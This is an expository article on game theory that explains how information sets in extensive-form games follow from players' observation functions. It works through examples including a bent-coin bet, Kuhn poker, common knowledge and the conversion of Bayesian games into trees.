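# How Information Sets Follow from What Players Observe of Nature's Move

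## Game trees, chance moves and two kinds of ignorance

In game theory, the extensive form describes a game move by move. Its core is a branching diagram called the game tree, which shows who moves when, what each player can do at each turn and what everyone receives at the end. The tree also marks what the players know, mainly through information sets, which group together points that the player about to move cannot tell apart. For example, a bridge player who has seen only one hand must choose a card without knowing how the other cards were dealt, so the information set includes every deal that fits what the player has seen.

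Information sets therefore depend on what players observe, and in many games the event to observe is a chance event at the start, such as the deal. *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (Holzman, 2012) includes competing firms, election candidates and even genes among the players that the same diagrams can describe.

### One coin, two trees

A bent coin lands heads two times in three. Someone tosses it, and a bettor then bets on heads (h) or tails (t), winning 1 if the bet is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. In the first version, the bettor sees how the coin landed before choosing.

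```
                 nature
            2/3 /      \ 1/3
               /        \
          heads          tails
            |              |
          bettor         bettor
          /    \         /    \
         h      t       h      t
        +1      -1     -1      +1
```

Play starts at the root, at the top of the tree, and moves down. The toss is a move by nature, as game theorists call chance when they treat it as a player. Nature has no interests, and its moves follow fixed probabilities, here 2/3 and 1/3. A decision point is a point where an ordinary player has to choose, and the bettor has two. A history is the sequence of moves from the root to a given point. The bettor's decision points have the histories (heads) and (tails), and four complete histories, such as (heads, h), run to the bottom of the tree. The number at the end of each is the bettor's payoff, which measures how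 much the bettor values that ending.

In the second version a cup covers the coin until the bet is down.

```
                 nature
            2/3 /      \ 1/3
               /        \
          heads          tails
            |              |
          bettor - - - - bettor
          /    \         /    \
         h      t       h      t
        +1      -1     -1      +1
```

The second tree has the same moves, probabilities and payoffs as the first. It adds only a dashed line, which joins the two decision points into one information set. In the first tree, each decision point is its own information set.

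### Strategies, with and without the cup

A pure strategy names one action for every information set at which the player might have to move. Osborne (2005), in *Strategic and extensive games*, points out that this includes turns that the player's own earlier choices would rule out. When the coin is visible, the bettor has two information sets with two actions at each, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 pure strategies. The bettor can compare them by their expected payoffs, which are averages of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Always betting on heads, for example, has an expected payoff of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3.

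| Bet after heads | Bet after tails | Expected payoff | Possible under the cup? |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | h | 1/3 | yes |
| h | t | 1 | no |
| t | h | −1 | no |
| t | t | −1/3 | yes |

With the cup in place, the bettor has one information set and two strategies, h and t. The bettor can no longer always win by betting heads after heads and tails after tails, or always lose by doing the opposite, because both plans require knowing how the coin landed. The bettor's highest expected payoff is now 1/3.

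Information sets eliminate far more strategies in larger games. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* draws rock-paper-scissors as a tree in which Alice throws first and Bob second. Bob's three decision points are in a single information set, so he has three strategies. If he could see Alice's hand before throwing, he would have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, including one that beats her every time.

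Players can also randomise, in two ways. A mixed strategy picks a whole plan at random before play begins, while a behaviour strategy picks an action at random at each information set, independently of the picks at the others. Suppose the coin is visible. One bettor rolls a die before the toss and decides to bet heads if the roll is even and tails if it is odd, whatever the coin shows. Another waits for the toss and then rolls the die to choose between heads and tails. The first uses a mixed strategy and the second a behaviour strategy, but every ending of the game has the same probability under both. The mathematician Harold Kuhn proved that the two kinds of strategy are interchangeable in this sense whenever the players have perfect recall, meaning that no player forgets an earlier observation or an action of their own.

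### Nash equilibrium

A lone bettor only has to find the plan with the highest expected payoff. With several players, each player's best plan may depend on the others' plans. The usual solution is then a Nash equilibrium, which is a list of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own strategy.

The coin game gains a second player if nature is replaced by a rival who lays the coin heads up or tails up and receives whatever the bettor loses. If the coin is in view, the bettor matches it and wins in every equilibrium. If the cup covers it, the game is matching pennies, and no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. If the rival were sure to choose one side, the bettor would bet on it, and the rival would then want to turn the coin over. Osborne shows that in the only equilibrium, both players choose each side with probability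 1/2, for an expected payoff of 0. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has an equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

The rival and nature occupy the same place in the tree, but nature's probability of 2/3 is part of the game's description, while the rival's 1/2 comes from analysing the game. The rival's probability would be different with other payoffs.

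Matching pennies is normally a game of simultaneous moves, although the tree seems to put the rival first. This order is harmless because, as Holzman notes, one can always write simultaneous moves as successive ones, as long as the player who moves later learns nothing of the earlier choice. The dashed line is what matters for the bettor's decision.

### The formal definition

A partition is a division of a set into non-overlapping cells that together cover it. Holzman builds the extensive form out of two layers of partitions. The first sorts all the points at which play continues by their owner: V₀ holds nature's points, V₁ those of player 1, and so on. The second divides each player's set Vᵢ into cells, and these cells are player i's information sets. For the visible coin the bettor's partition is {{heads}, {tails}}, and for the covered coin it is {{heads, tails}}. Any information set has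 to meet two requirements:

1. All its points belong to one player.
2. The same actions are available at each of its points.

The second requirement is needed because the available actions can reveal the history. If the house let the bettor double the stake after heads but never after tails, the bettor could tell how the coin had landed from whether doubling was allowed, even with the coin under the cup. Osborne writes A(h) for the actions available after a history h and requires A(h) to be the same for every history in an information set. Two lines leaving different points of a tree are different objects, so Holzman instead requires an equal number of lines at each point in an information set and then attaches a shared set of labels to them. The labels let the bettor choose "h" without knowing which of the two lines marked h the choice will follow.

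Kuhn also required that no two points of an information set lie on the same path through the tree, a condition that *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem* (2020) includes in its summary of his model. Without this condition, a player could pass through the same information set twice in one game and be unable to tell the second visit from the first.

The partition is otherwise unrestricted. Osborne remarks that the general model allows arbitrary gaps in what players know of past actions. The modeller draws the dashed lines by hand, and the definition does not include the reason a player cannot distinguish two points. The lecture notes for MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) come closer to giving a reason when they describe the points of an information set as indistinguishable to the player "given his or her observations". An observation function formalizes that phrase by specifying what each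 player sees in each case.

### Where the idea came from

The extensive form dates from 1944, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Kuhn generalised it in 1953 in *Extensive Games and the Problem of Information*, where he argued that a geometrical model "clarifies the delicate problem of information". Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2005), in *Trees and Extensive Forms*, credit his version with using a tree to model the order of decisions. Osborne attributes the more recent description in terms of histories to the economist Ariel Rubinstein.

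Kuhn chose to begin with the tree and then partition its points. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem* (2021), a second paper with that title, contrasts this with Hans Witsenhausen's approach, which began with what each decision-maker knows and then recovered an order of moves, if one existed.

### Perfect and complete information

Game theorists distinguish a game from a play of it. Chess is a game, and the moves two people made on a particular afternoon are a play of it. A player can be ignorant of either, and the two kinds of ignorance have confusingly similar names.

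A game has perfect information if every player, at every turn, knows all the moves so far, including nature's. Every information set in the tree then contains a single point. Otherwise, the game has imperfect information. Under this definition, which is Holzman's, the bet on a visible coin has perfect information, and so does backgammon, because both players see each roll of the dice before they act on it. Some writers don't count any game with dice as having perfect information, because nobody knows the future rolls.

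Suppose two players alternate, see every move, use no dice and must finish within a fixed number of moves. Holzman gives von Neumann's theorem that either one of them has a strategy that guarantees a win or both have strategies that guarantee at least a draw. The proof works back from the end of the tree, settling each decision point separately. The theorem can fail when information is imperfect, as in matching pennies. Neither player has a pure strategy that guarantees anything, and the backward argument fails at the bettor's information set because h is right at one point, t is right at the other, and the bettor has to make the same choice at both.

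A game has complete information when its description is common knowledge, meaning that every player knows it, every player knows that the others know it, and so on without end. The description covers the rules, the probabilities of chance moves, who learns what and when, and every player's payoffs. If some player does not know part of it, information is incomplete. The bettor facing the cup has complete information, because the only thing hidden is which way up the coin lies. A bettor who did not know how the coin was bent, or what a winning bet would pay, would have incomplete information.

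All four combinations occur:

| | Complete information | Incomplete information |
|---|---|---|
| **Perfect information** | Chess between players who both simply want to win | Chess against an opponent who may or may not be content with a draw |
| **Imperfect information** | Bridge, where the rules are common knowledge and the other hands are hidden | A sealed-bid auction in which no bidder knows what the object is worth to the others |

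The chess player in the right-hand column sees every move but does not know the opponent's goals. The standard treatment of incomplete information, due to the economist John Harsanyi, replaces the unknown part of the game with a chance move that some players do not see. A game with an unseen move has imperfect information by definition, so the chess game has imperfect information when modeled this way.

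Authors disagree on how to distinguish complete from incomplete information. Osborne discusses players who are unsure of one another's payoffs and calls their information about the situation "imperfect", although this is a clear case of incomplete information in Holzman's sense. Osborne's term makes sense if one already has Harsanyi's replacement in mind. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Games* instead calls a game complete when its information sets are single points and incomplete when they contain several, which is Holzman's distinction between perfect and imperfect information. Under the survey's usage, bridge has incomplete information, although all the players know the rules.

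## How an observation function produces information sets

Let Ω be the set of nature's possible opening moves. Each element ω of Ω is a state, which must settle everything uncertain that matters to the players. Player i's observation function, τᵢ: Ω → Tᵢ, assigns to each state ω the observation τᵢ(ω) that player i makes when ω occurs, where Tᵢ is the set of observations player i might make. In *A Course in Game Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (1994) use the economists' term "signal function" for τᵢ and call each tᵢ in Tᵢ a type of player i. A player's type represents what the player has seen and everything the player knows on seeing it.

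Suppose nature rolls a die, so that Ω = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}, and a caller tells Ann only whether the number is odd or even. Her observation function τ equals "odd" at 1, 3 and 5 and "even" at 2, 4 and 6. If she hears "odd", she can rule out the even numbers, which leaves the set τ⁻¹(odd) = {1, 3, 5}. In general, τᵢ⁻¹(tᵢ) is the set of all states in which player i observes tᵢ. Ann has to know the whole function to rule out numbers this way, because she could not exclude any of them without knowing when the caller says "odd".

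### From observations to a partition

Two states ω and ω′ look the same to player i when τᵢ(ω) = τᵢ(ω′). "Looks the same as" is then an equivalence relation, which means that it has three properties:

1. Every state looks the same as itself.
2. If ω looks the same as ω′, then ω′ looks the same as ω.
3. If ω looks the same as ω′, and ω′ looks the same as ω″, then ω looks the same as ω″.

The relation "player i observes the same thing in both states" is reflexive, symmetric and transitive because equality between observations is. The classes of an equivalence relation always form a partition, so the sets τᵢ⁻¹(tᵢ) are the cells of a partition of Ω. More directly, player i makes exactly one observation in each state, so each state belongs to exactly one cell.

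The third property is the hardest to satisfy. Someone who judges bathwater by hand may be unable to tell 30 degrees from 31, or 31 from 32, and so on up the scale, yet easily tell 30 from 40. No observation function produces this pattern, because equal observations at each step would make the observation at 30 equal to the one at 40. Rasmusen (2009) makes a similar point about game trees. If a point J3 belonged to both {J2, J3} and {J3, J4}, a player who reached J3 would not know which set they were in, so the two would be one information set.

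Only the partition matters, not the names of the observations. If the caller shows Ann a red light for odd and a green light for even instead of saying the words, her cells are still {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6}. Kovarik and Lisy (2019), in *Problems with the EFG formalism*, imagine a player who receives the message "Ugh!" and can conclude only that the game is at one of the points that produce it. Because the names don't matter, Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Bayesian Games*, identify each observation with its cell.

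Conversely, every partition comes from some observation function, since one can let τᵢ(ω) be the cell that contains ω. A modeller can therefore start from either, but the function is often easier to write down because it describes an event in the game, such as a player looking at a card.

### Coarse and fine observations

If τᵢ is constant, the partition has a single cell, Ω, and the player learns nothing, like the bettor when a cup covers the coin. If τᵢ is one-to-one, each state produces a different observation, so every cell contains a single state and the player learns the state exactly, like the bettor when the coin is visible.

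Most observations lie between these extremes. Suppose Ben learns whether the die shows an odd or an even number and also whether the number is above 3. His partition is {{1, 3}, {5}, {2}, {4, 6}}. It refines Ann's partition because it can be formed by splitting her cells. Equivalently, Ann's observation can be worked out from Ben's, since "odd and low" implies "odd". Rasmusen formally defines better information as a finer partition, although a player with better information in this sense may get a lower payoff once other players respond to it.

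Some partitions are not comparable. Carl learns only whether the number is above 3, so his cells are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. Ann can tell 1 from 2 and Carl cannot, while Carl can tell 1 from 5 and Ann cannot. If Ann and Carl pool their observations, both get Ben's partition, whose cells are the overlaps between Ann's cells and Carl's.

### Probabilities within a cell

Let p(ω) be the prior probability of state ω, before player i has observed anything. The definition of conditional probability gives the posterior, which is the probability after the observation:

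P(ω | tᵢ) = P(ω and tᵢ) / P(tᵢ)

If ω is in the cell τᵢ⁻¹(tᵢ), player i is certain to observe tᵢ in that state, so the numerator is simply p(ω). The denominator is the total probability of the states that produce tᵢ. The posterior is therefore

p(ω) / p(τᵢ⁻¹(tᵢ))

for every state in the cell and 0 for every state outside it. The formula needs a denominator above zero, so each observation must have a positive prior probability. Ohio State University's *Bayesian Games* points out that this costs no generality, because the modeller can delete any observation that has no chance of occurring.

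For example, suppose the die is loaded and shows 6 half the time and each other number one time in ten. The prior probability of an even number is 1/10 + 1/10 + 1/2 = 7/10. If Ann hears "even", her posterior for 6 is (1/2) / (7/10) = 5/7, and for 2 and 4 it is 1/7 each. The observation eliminates the states outside the cell and scales up the probabilities of the others by the same factor, so 6 is still five times as likely as 2.

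A state also determines what every other player sees, so a posterior over states includes beliefs about other players' observations. If Ann hears that a fair die came up "odd", she assigns probability 1/3 to each of 1, 3 and 5. She therefore assigns probability 2/3 to Ben having learned "odd and low" and 1/3 to his having learned "odd and high".

### Noisy observations

An observation function gives one observation in each state, which seems to leave no room for an unreliable instrument. Suppose that a pipe is equally likely to be cracked or sound, and that a sensor gives the right report 80% of the time in either case. If the only states are "cracked" and "sound", no function describes the sensor, because both reports can occur in both states. The solution is to make the sensor's error part of the state:

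| Pipe | Sensor | Prior probability | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| cracked | right | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | "cracked" |
| cracked | wrong | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | "sound" |
| sound | wrong | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | "cracked" |
| sound | right | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | "sound" |

The report is now a function of the state, and each report corresponds to a cell of two states. After the report "cracked", the posterior probability of a crack is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. This equals the sensor's accuracy only because the pipe was initially equally likely to be cracked or intact. If one pipe in a hundred were cracked, the probability of a crack after the same report would be 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.198), or about 0.04.

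The same method works for any noisy observation. If a player sees s with probability q(s | ω) in state ω, let the new states be the pairs (ω, s), with prior probabilities p(ω)q(s | ω), and let the player observe s. The posterior probability of ω is p(ω)q(s | ω) divided by the sum of that product over all original states, which is Bayes's rule. The Ohio State notes handle noise this way. *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) describes the equivalent step of adding a hidden variable to the state.

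If there are several observers, the modeller also has to decide how their errors are related. Osborne and Rubinstein's 2001 notes include a game in which three experts examine a patient who needs one of two treatments. Each expert independently reaches the right conclusion with probability q > 1/2. A state specifies the right treatment and which experts are mistaken, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 states, and each expert's partition has two cells of eight states. If the experts all relied on a single laboratory result, they would be right or wrong together, so four states would be enough and all three experts would have the same partition.

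### From states to decision points

In the game tree, nature moves first and has one branch for each state. The history of any later decision point therefore begins with a state and continues with the players' moves, as in (ω, a, b). By the time player i reaches that point, they have made the observation τᵢ(ω) and may also have seen some of the later moves. For each decision point h of player i, let Oᵢ(h) be the complete list of what the player has seen and done on the way to h. Two of player i's decision points, h and h′, are in the same information set exactly when

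Oᵢ(h) = Oᵢ(h′).

Kovarik and Lisy define information sets from observations by the same test of equality that divided the states into cells, and it partitions the player's decision points for the same reason. Using a complete list of observations assumes that the player forgets nothing.

The bent coin provides a small example. Ann sees how the coin lands and bets on heads (h) or tails (t), and then Ben bets. Ben has four decision points, and his information sets depend on what he has seen:

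| Ben sees the coin | Ben sees Ann's bet | Ben's information sets |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | {(heads, h), (heads, t), (tails, h), (tails, t)} |
| yes | no | {(heads, h), (heads, t)} and {(tails, h), (tails, t)} |
| no | yes | {(heads, h), (tails, h)} and {(heads, t), (tails, t)} |
| yes | yes | four sets of one point each |

In the third row, Ben can probably guess how the coin landed, because Ann has every reason to bet on the side she saw. But his information set after she bets on heads still contains (tails, h), because an information set includes every point that fits what the player has observed, even points that sensible opponents would never reach. Rasmusen explains that the tree should show only what the rules of the game fix, and deductions from another player's behaviour depend on predicting how that player will act.

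### Available actions

All points in an information set must belong to one player and offer the same actions. The construction always meets the first requirement but can fail the second. Suppose the house covers the coin but allows doubling only after heads. If the modeller makes the observation function constant, the two decision points fall into one information set even though the player can double at only one of them.

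The observation function omits which bets the house allows, although the bettor sees them and they differ between the two states. The modeller can correct this error by replacing Oᵢ(h) with the pair (Oᵢ(h), A(h)), where A(h) is the set of actions available at h. Any two points with the same pair then have the same actions. In Kovařík and colleagues' model, players always learn which actions are legal, either by deduction or by being told.

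In the coin game, the correction separates heads from tails, so the bettor can tell which side is up despite the cup. To keep the coin hidden, the rules must allow the same bets in both states. For example, the house could let the bettor ask to double in either state and announce only after the bet whether it accepts.

### Kuhn poker

Real poker has too many deals to list by hand. Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950) reduced the pack to three cards, which makes it possible to derive every information set. Kuhn numbered the cards, but Farina's *Foundations of extensive-form games* (2024) calls them Jack, Queen and King, in rising order.

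Each player puts in an ante of 1 and receives one card, which the other player cannot see. Player 1 then either passes or bets 1 more, and player 2 replies. Player 1 has a second turn only after passing and facing a bet. There are five possible courses of betting:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | | The higher card wins 1 |
| pass | bet | pass | Player 2 wins 1 |
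| pass | bet | bet | The higher card wins 2 |
| bet | pass | | Player 1 wins 1 |
| bet | bet | | The higher card wins 2 |

The states are the possible deals. Player 1 can receive any of three cards and player 2 either of the other two, so there are six deals, each with probability 1/6. Let KJ stand for the deal in which player 1 has the King and player 2 the Jack. Player 1's observation function picks out the first letter, so τ₁(KJ) = K, and player 2's picks out the second, so τ₂(KJ) = J. The two partitions of the six deals are:

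- Player 1: {JQ, JK}, {QJ, QK}, {KJ, KQ}
- Player 2: {QJ, KJ}, {JQ, KQ}, {JK, QK}

Every cell has a prior probability of 2/6, so each deal in it has a posterior of (1/6) / (2/6) = 1/2. For example, a player who sees the Queen believes the opponent is equally likely to hold the Jack or the King.

Both players see all the betting. At each decision point, the list O(h) therefore consists of the player's own card and the bets and passes so far. Each entry in the next table gives the deals in one information set:

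| Own card | Player 1, first turn | Player 1, after pass and bet | Player 2, after a pass | Player 2, after a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | JQ, JK | JQ, JK | QJ, KJ | QJ, KJ |
| Queen | QJ, QK | QJ, QK | JQ, KQ | JQ, KQ |
| King | KJ, KQ | KJ, KQ | JK, QK | JK, QK |

Each player has six information sets, with two decision points in each. Any of the five betting sequences can follow each of the six deals, so the tree has 6 × 5 = 30 end points.

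Each player has two actions at each of six information sets, which gives 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies. *Kuhn Poker Description*, a software example, also reports 64. Kuhn counted 64 for player 2 but only 27 for player 1, because he left out choices at turns that player 1's own first move rules out. The standard definition of a strategy includes those choices. For each card, Kuhn gave player 1 three plans (bet, pass then pass again, or pass then bet), for a total of 3³ = 27.

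Kuhn showed that with best play on both sides, player 1 loses an average of 1/18 per game. If both cards were face up, the average would be 0, because the higher card would win the ante and neither player could gain by betting. Hidden cards make bluffing worthwhile, so when player 2 holds the Jack and player 1 passes, player 2 should bet one time in three. The bluff can succeed because player 1, when holding the Queen, is in the same information set whether player 2 is betting on the Jack or on the King.

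Farina changes what the players observe in three ways and leaves the moves and payoffs alone. The number of information sets follows from the new observations:

| Rule | Player 1's information sets | Player 2's information sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 6 | 6 |
| Player 1 also sees player 2's card | 12 | 6 |
| Player 2 does not see their own card | 6 | 2 |
| Player 1 sees their own card only after passing | 4 | 6 |

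In the last row, player 1's first turn is a single information set containing all six deals. After a pass and a bet, player 1 has looked at the card, which gives three more information sets of two points each. Here, what player 1 sees of the deal depends on their own action. A function of the state alone cannot represent this, but the list O(h) can, because it varies between points in the tree.

### Knowing an event

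An event is a set of states. In Osborne and Rubinstein's 1994 textbook, player i knows an event E in state ω if the player's cell containing ω lies inside E, so that E occurs in every state the player considers possible. Kᵢ(E) is the set of states in which player i knows E.

In Kuhn poker, let E = {QJ, KJ, KQ} be the event that player 1 has the higher card. Player 1 knows E when they see the King, so K₁(E) = {KJ, KQ}. Player 2 knows E when they see the Jack, so K₂(E) = {QJ, KJ}. Both players know that player 1 has the higher card only at KJ.

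K₂(E) is itself an event, so player 1 may or may not know it. At KJ, player 1 sees the King and considers KQ possible too. If the deal were KQ, player 2 would have the Queen and would not know who was ahead. So player 1 does not know that player 2 knows E. K₁(K₂(E)) is empty, because none of player 1's cells lies inside {QJ, KJ}.

### Common knowledge

An event is mutual knowledge if every player knows it. It is common knowledge if, in addition, every player knows that every player knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) credits Morris Friedell with the first mathematical analysis of the idea, in 1967, and the philosopher David Lewis with the first full philosophical analysis, in 1969. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the economist Robert Aumann showed how to check all of these conditions in one step. He used the meet, which is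 the finest partition that every player's partition refines. An event is common knowledge in a state if it contains the cell of the meet in which that state lies.

Two states are linked if at least one player cannot tell them apart. Each cell of the meet contains all the states that can be reached from one another through a chain of links. For example, a train may be on time, slightly late, very late or cancelled. A loudspeaker announces any cancellation to everyone. Ann sees whether the train arrives on time, but leaves if it does not. Ben is elsewhere and receives a refund notice if the train is very late.

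| | Cells |
|---|---|
| Ann | {on time}, {slightly late, very late}, {cancelled} |
| Ben | {on time, slightly late}, {very late}, {cancelled} |
| Meet | {on time, slightly late, very late}, {cancelled} |

Ben cannot tell "on time" from "slightly late", and Ann cannot tell "slightly late" from "very late", so a chain links all three. Whenever the train runs, it is common knowledge between them that it is running.

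Let E be the event that the train is on time or slightly late, and suppose that it is on time. Ann knows E because she saw the train arrive, and Ben knows E because he received no notice. Ann also knows that Ben knows E. But Ben considers it possible that the train was slightly late, in which case Ann could not rule out a long delay. Ben therefore does not know that Ann knows E, so E is mutual knowledge but not common knowledge. The same conclusion follows from the meet, because the cell containing "on time" also contains "very late", which is outside E.

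The meet correctly identifies common knowledge in general for two reasons. First, each of its cells is a union of whole cells of every player's partition. If such a cell F occurs, every player therefore knows F, every player knows that the others know F, and so on without end. Second, if a chain of links leads from the true state to a state outside E, then somebody considers it possible that somebody else considers it possible, and so on, that E is false. At least one of the statements required for common knowledge of E then fails.

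In Kuhn poker, the chain JQ–JK–QK–QJ–KJ–KQ connects all six deals. Player 1 cannot tell the first two deals apart, player 2 cannot tell the second and third apart, and the links continue to alternate between the players. The meet is therefore the whole set of deals, so before the betting starts, the only common knowledge about the deal is what the rules guarantee, such as that the players have different cards.

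A public announcement can change what people can work out even if everyone already knows it is true. Osborne and Rubinstein's textbook includes a puzzle about people who can see everyone's hat but their own. With two people and two colours, the states are WW, WB, BW and BB, where the first letter is the colour of the first person's hat. The first person's cells are {WW, BW} and {WB, BB}, and the second person's are {WW, WB} and {BW, BB}. If both hats are white, each person knows that at least one hat is white, but this is not common knowledge because the two people's cells together link all four states, including BB.

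Someone now announces that at least one hat is white and starts to count, asking people to raise a hand once they know their own colour. The announcement removes BB from every cell. In state WB, the first person would know their own hat was white and raise a hand at the count of one. In state BW, the second person would do so. When neither hand goes up, both people can eliminate WB and BW. Only WW remains, and both raise a hand at the count of two.

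### Mistakes that an observation function cannot represent

A player's cell always contains the true state, because ω belongs to τᵢ⁻¹(τᵢ(ω)). An observation can still mislead the player. An engineer who receives a false report of a crack assigns probability 0.8 to a crack, even though the cell also contains the true state, in which the pipe is sound and the sensor is wrong.

Another engineer might be convinced that the sensor never errs. After a false report, this engineer would rule out the true state, but the cell that an observation function produces always contains the true state. The modeller can instead give this engineer a prior that assigns zero probability to sensor errors. The mistake is then in the prior, which differs from the probabilities of nature's move, and the cells stay the same.

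A partition also cannot describe the information of someone who overlooks what their own ignorance implies. Suppose a fire alarm always rings when there is a fire and never otherwise. Someone who hears it knows there is a fire. When it is silent, the same person does not think about the alarm and considers both a fire and no fire possible. The sets {fire} and {fire, no fire} overlap, so they are not the cells of a partition. Samet showed in 1990 that information generally fails to form a partition when people are ignorant of their own ignorance.

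An exercise about faulty memory in Osborne and Rubinstein leads to the same problem. A person hears a whole number n and later remembers only that it was n − 1, n or n + 1. After hearing 5, the person considers 4, 5 and 6 possible. If the number had been 4, the person would consider 3 possible, and if it had been 6, they would consider 7 possible. Someone who understood how their own memory worked could therefore rule out 4 and 6 and conclude that the number was 5.

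## Converting a Bayesian game into a tree, step by step

States and observation functions describe what players know. A game also needs actions and payoffs. In a dispute that Osborne and Rubinstein use as an example, two people decide at the same moment whether to fight or yield. Player 2 is either strong or weak and knows which, but player 1 does not. Each cell of the following table gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's:

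| | Strong player 2 fights | Strong player 2 yields | Weak player 2 fights | Weak player 2 yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 fights** | −1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| **Player 1 yields** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

The table, the probability α that player 2 is strong and a statement of who knows what together form a Bayesian game.

### The definition

Osborne and Rubinstein define a Bayesian game by listing its parts:

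- a finite set N of players
- a finite set Ω of states
- for each player i, a set Aᵢ of actions
- for each player i, a finite set Tᵢ of types and an observation function τᵢ: Ω → Tᵢ
- for each player i, a prior belief pᵢ over the states, which gives every type of player i a positive probability
- for each player i, preferences over lotteries whose prizes are pairs (a, ω), where a lists one action for each player

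The preferences concern lotteries because a player who does not know the state cannot be sure which pair (a, ω) an action will lead to. If players maximise expected payoffs, a payoff function uᵢ(a, ω) can represent these preferences. All players choose at once, and each knows only their own type. Player i's action set Aᵢ is the same in every state, so players cannot infer the state from the actions available to them.

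In the dispute, Ω = {strong, weak} and both players have the actions f (fight) and y (yield). Player 1's observation function is constant, so player 1 has one type. Player 2's is one-to-one, so player 2 has two types.

Other sources arrange the same information differently. Leyton-Brown and Wright's lecture slides, *Bayesian Games*, start with a set of games that differ only in their payoffs and give each player a partition of that set, so each game serves as a state. Narahari's (2012) lecture notes, *Game Theory*, start with the types and specify what each type believes about the other players' types. A state is then a list of types, one for each player, and τᵢ picks out the i-th entry.

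### The four steps

The definition lets each player have a different prior, but a branch at the root of a tree has only one probability. The conversion therefore needs a common prior p, from which all players' beliefs follow.

1. Draw nature's decision point at the root, with one branch for each state ω, and give that branch the probability p(ω).
2. Put the players in any order. Let each of them move once on every path, with one branch for each action in Aᵢ.
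3. Join two of player i's decision points into one information set if τᵢ has the same value at the states in their histories. Ignore any moves that other players have made in between.
4. Each complete history now consists of a state ω and a list of actions a. Write the payoffs uᵢ(a, ω) at its end.

Step 3 is the simplest case of the earlier test Oᵢ(h) = Oᵢ(h′). Player i has seen none of the other players' moves and has not yet acted, so the list Oᵢ(h) contains only τᵢ(ω), and each type has exactly one information set.

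The resulting tree meets every requirement on information sets, because player i has the same actions Aᵢ at every point in a set and moves only once on any path. Moving only once also gives each player perfect recall.

For the dispute, the steps produce this tree:

```
                            nature
                    α   /             \  1-α
                  /                         \
            strong                           weak
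               |                               |
           player 1 - - - - - - - - - - -  player 1
           /       \                       /       \
         f           y                   f           y
   player 2 - - -  player 2        player 2 - - -  player 2
    /     \         /     \         /     \         /     \
   f       y       f       y       f       y       f       y
 -1,1     1,0     0,1     0,0     1,-1    1,0     0,1     0,0
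```

Player 1's two points form one information set. Player 2's four points form two information sets, one for the strong type and one for the weak type. In each set, player 2 knows their own strength but not whether player 1 has decided to fight.

### Why the order of the players does not matter

The tree puts player 1 first, although the players choose simultaneously. If player 2 went first, player 2 would have two decision points, each in its own information set, and player 1 would have four, all in a single information set. Both trees give the same results.

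In either tree, a pure strategy for player i is a function sᵢ: Tᵢ → Aᵢ, which assigns an action to each type. In state ω, player i has type τᵢ(ω) and takes the action sᵢ(τᵢ(ω)). This action does not depend on what anyone else has done, so the same state and strategies lead to the same actions in both trees. Each combination of strategies therefore gives the same payoffs with the same probabilities in both trees, so the best replies and equilibria are also the same.

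This is a simple case of a general result. Thompson identified four changes to a tree, including interchanging simultaneous moves, that preserve its reduced normal form. This form is the table of payoffs for all combinations of strategies, after merging any strategies that always have the same effect. As *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures* (2019) recounts, Thompson showed that two finite games have the same reduced normal form, apart from labels, exactly when a series of these changes turns one into the other. *Set-theoretic equivalence of extensive-form games* uses a narrower equivalence, for which interchanging simultaneous moves is the only change needed.

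A tree has to put one player first, even when the game looks the same from both players' positions. *The canonical extensive form of a game form Part II. Representation* points out that this can destroy the game's symmetry, and that the order may affect which of several equilibria stands out to the players. The order doesn't change the set of equilibria, so it matters only for predicting which one people will choose.

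### The size of the tree

Write |X| for the number of elements in a set X. The tree has

|Ω| × |A₁| × |A₂| × … × |Aₙ|

end points, because every state can occur with every combination of actions. Player i has |Tᵢ| information sets and |Aᵢ| to the power |Tᵢ| pure strategies, since a strategy makes a separate choice among |Aᵢ| actions for each type.

Leyton-Brown and Wright draw the tree of a game in which nature chooses among four two-player games with two actions each:

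| Game | Probability |
|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0.3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.1 |
| A coordination game | 0.2 |
| Battle of the sexes | 0.4 |

Player 1 learns only whether the game is one of the top two or the bottom two, and Player 2 learns only whether it is in an odd or an even row. Each player therefore has two types. The tree has 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 end points.

Narahari describes a much larger game, taken from a textbook by Roger Myerson. A seller and a buyer each know what an object is worth to them. Each value is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100. They simultaneously name prices from 0 to 100, and trade at the average of the two if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. The game has 100 × 100 states, and each player has 101 actions.

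| | Dispute | Four games | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 2 | 4 | 10,000 |
| End points | 8 | 16 | 102,010,000 |
| Information sets of player 1 | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| Information sets of player 2 | 2 | 2 | 100 |
| Pure strategies of player 1 | 2 | 4 | 101¹⁰⁰ |
| Pure strategies of player 2 | 4 | 4 | 101¹⁰⁰ |

The number 101¹⁰⁰ is about 2.7 × 10²⁰⁰. One extra type adds a single information set but multiplies the number of strategies by 101.

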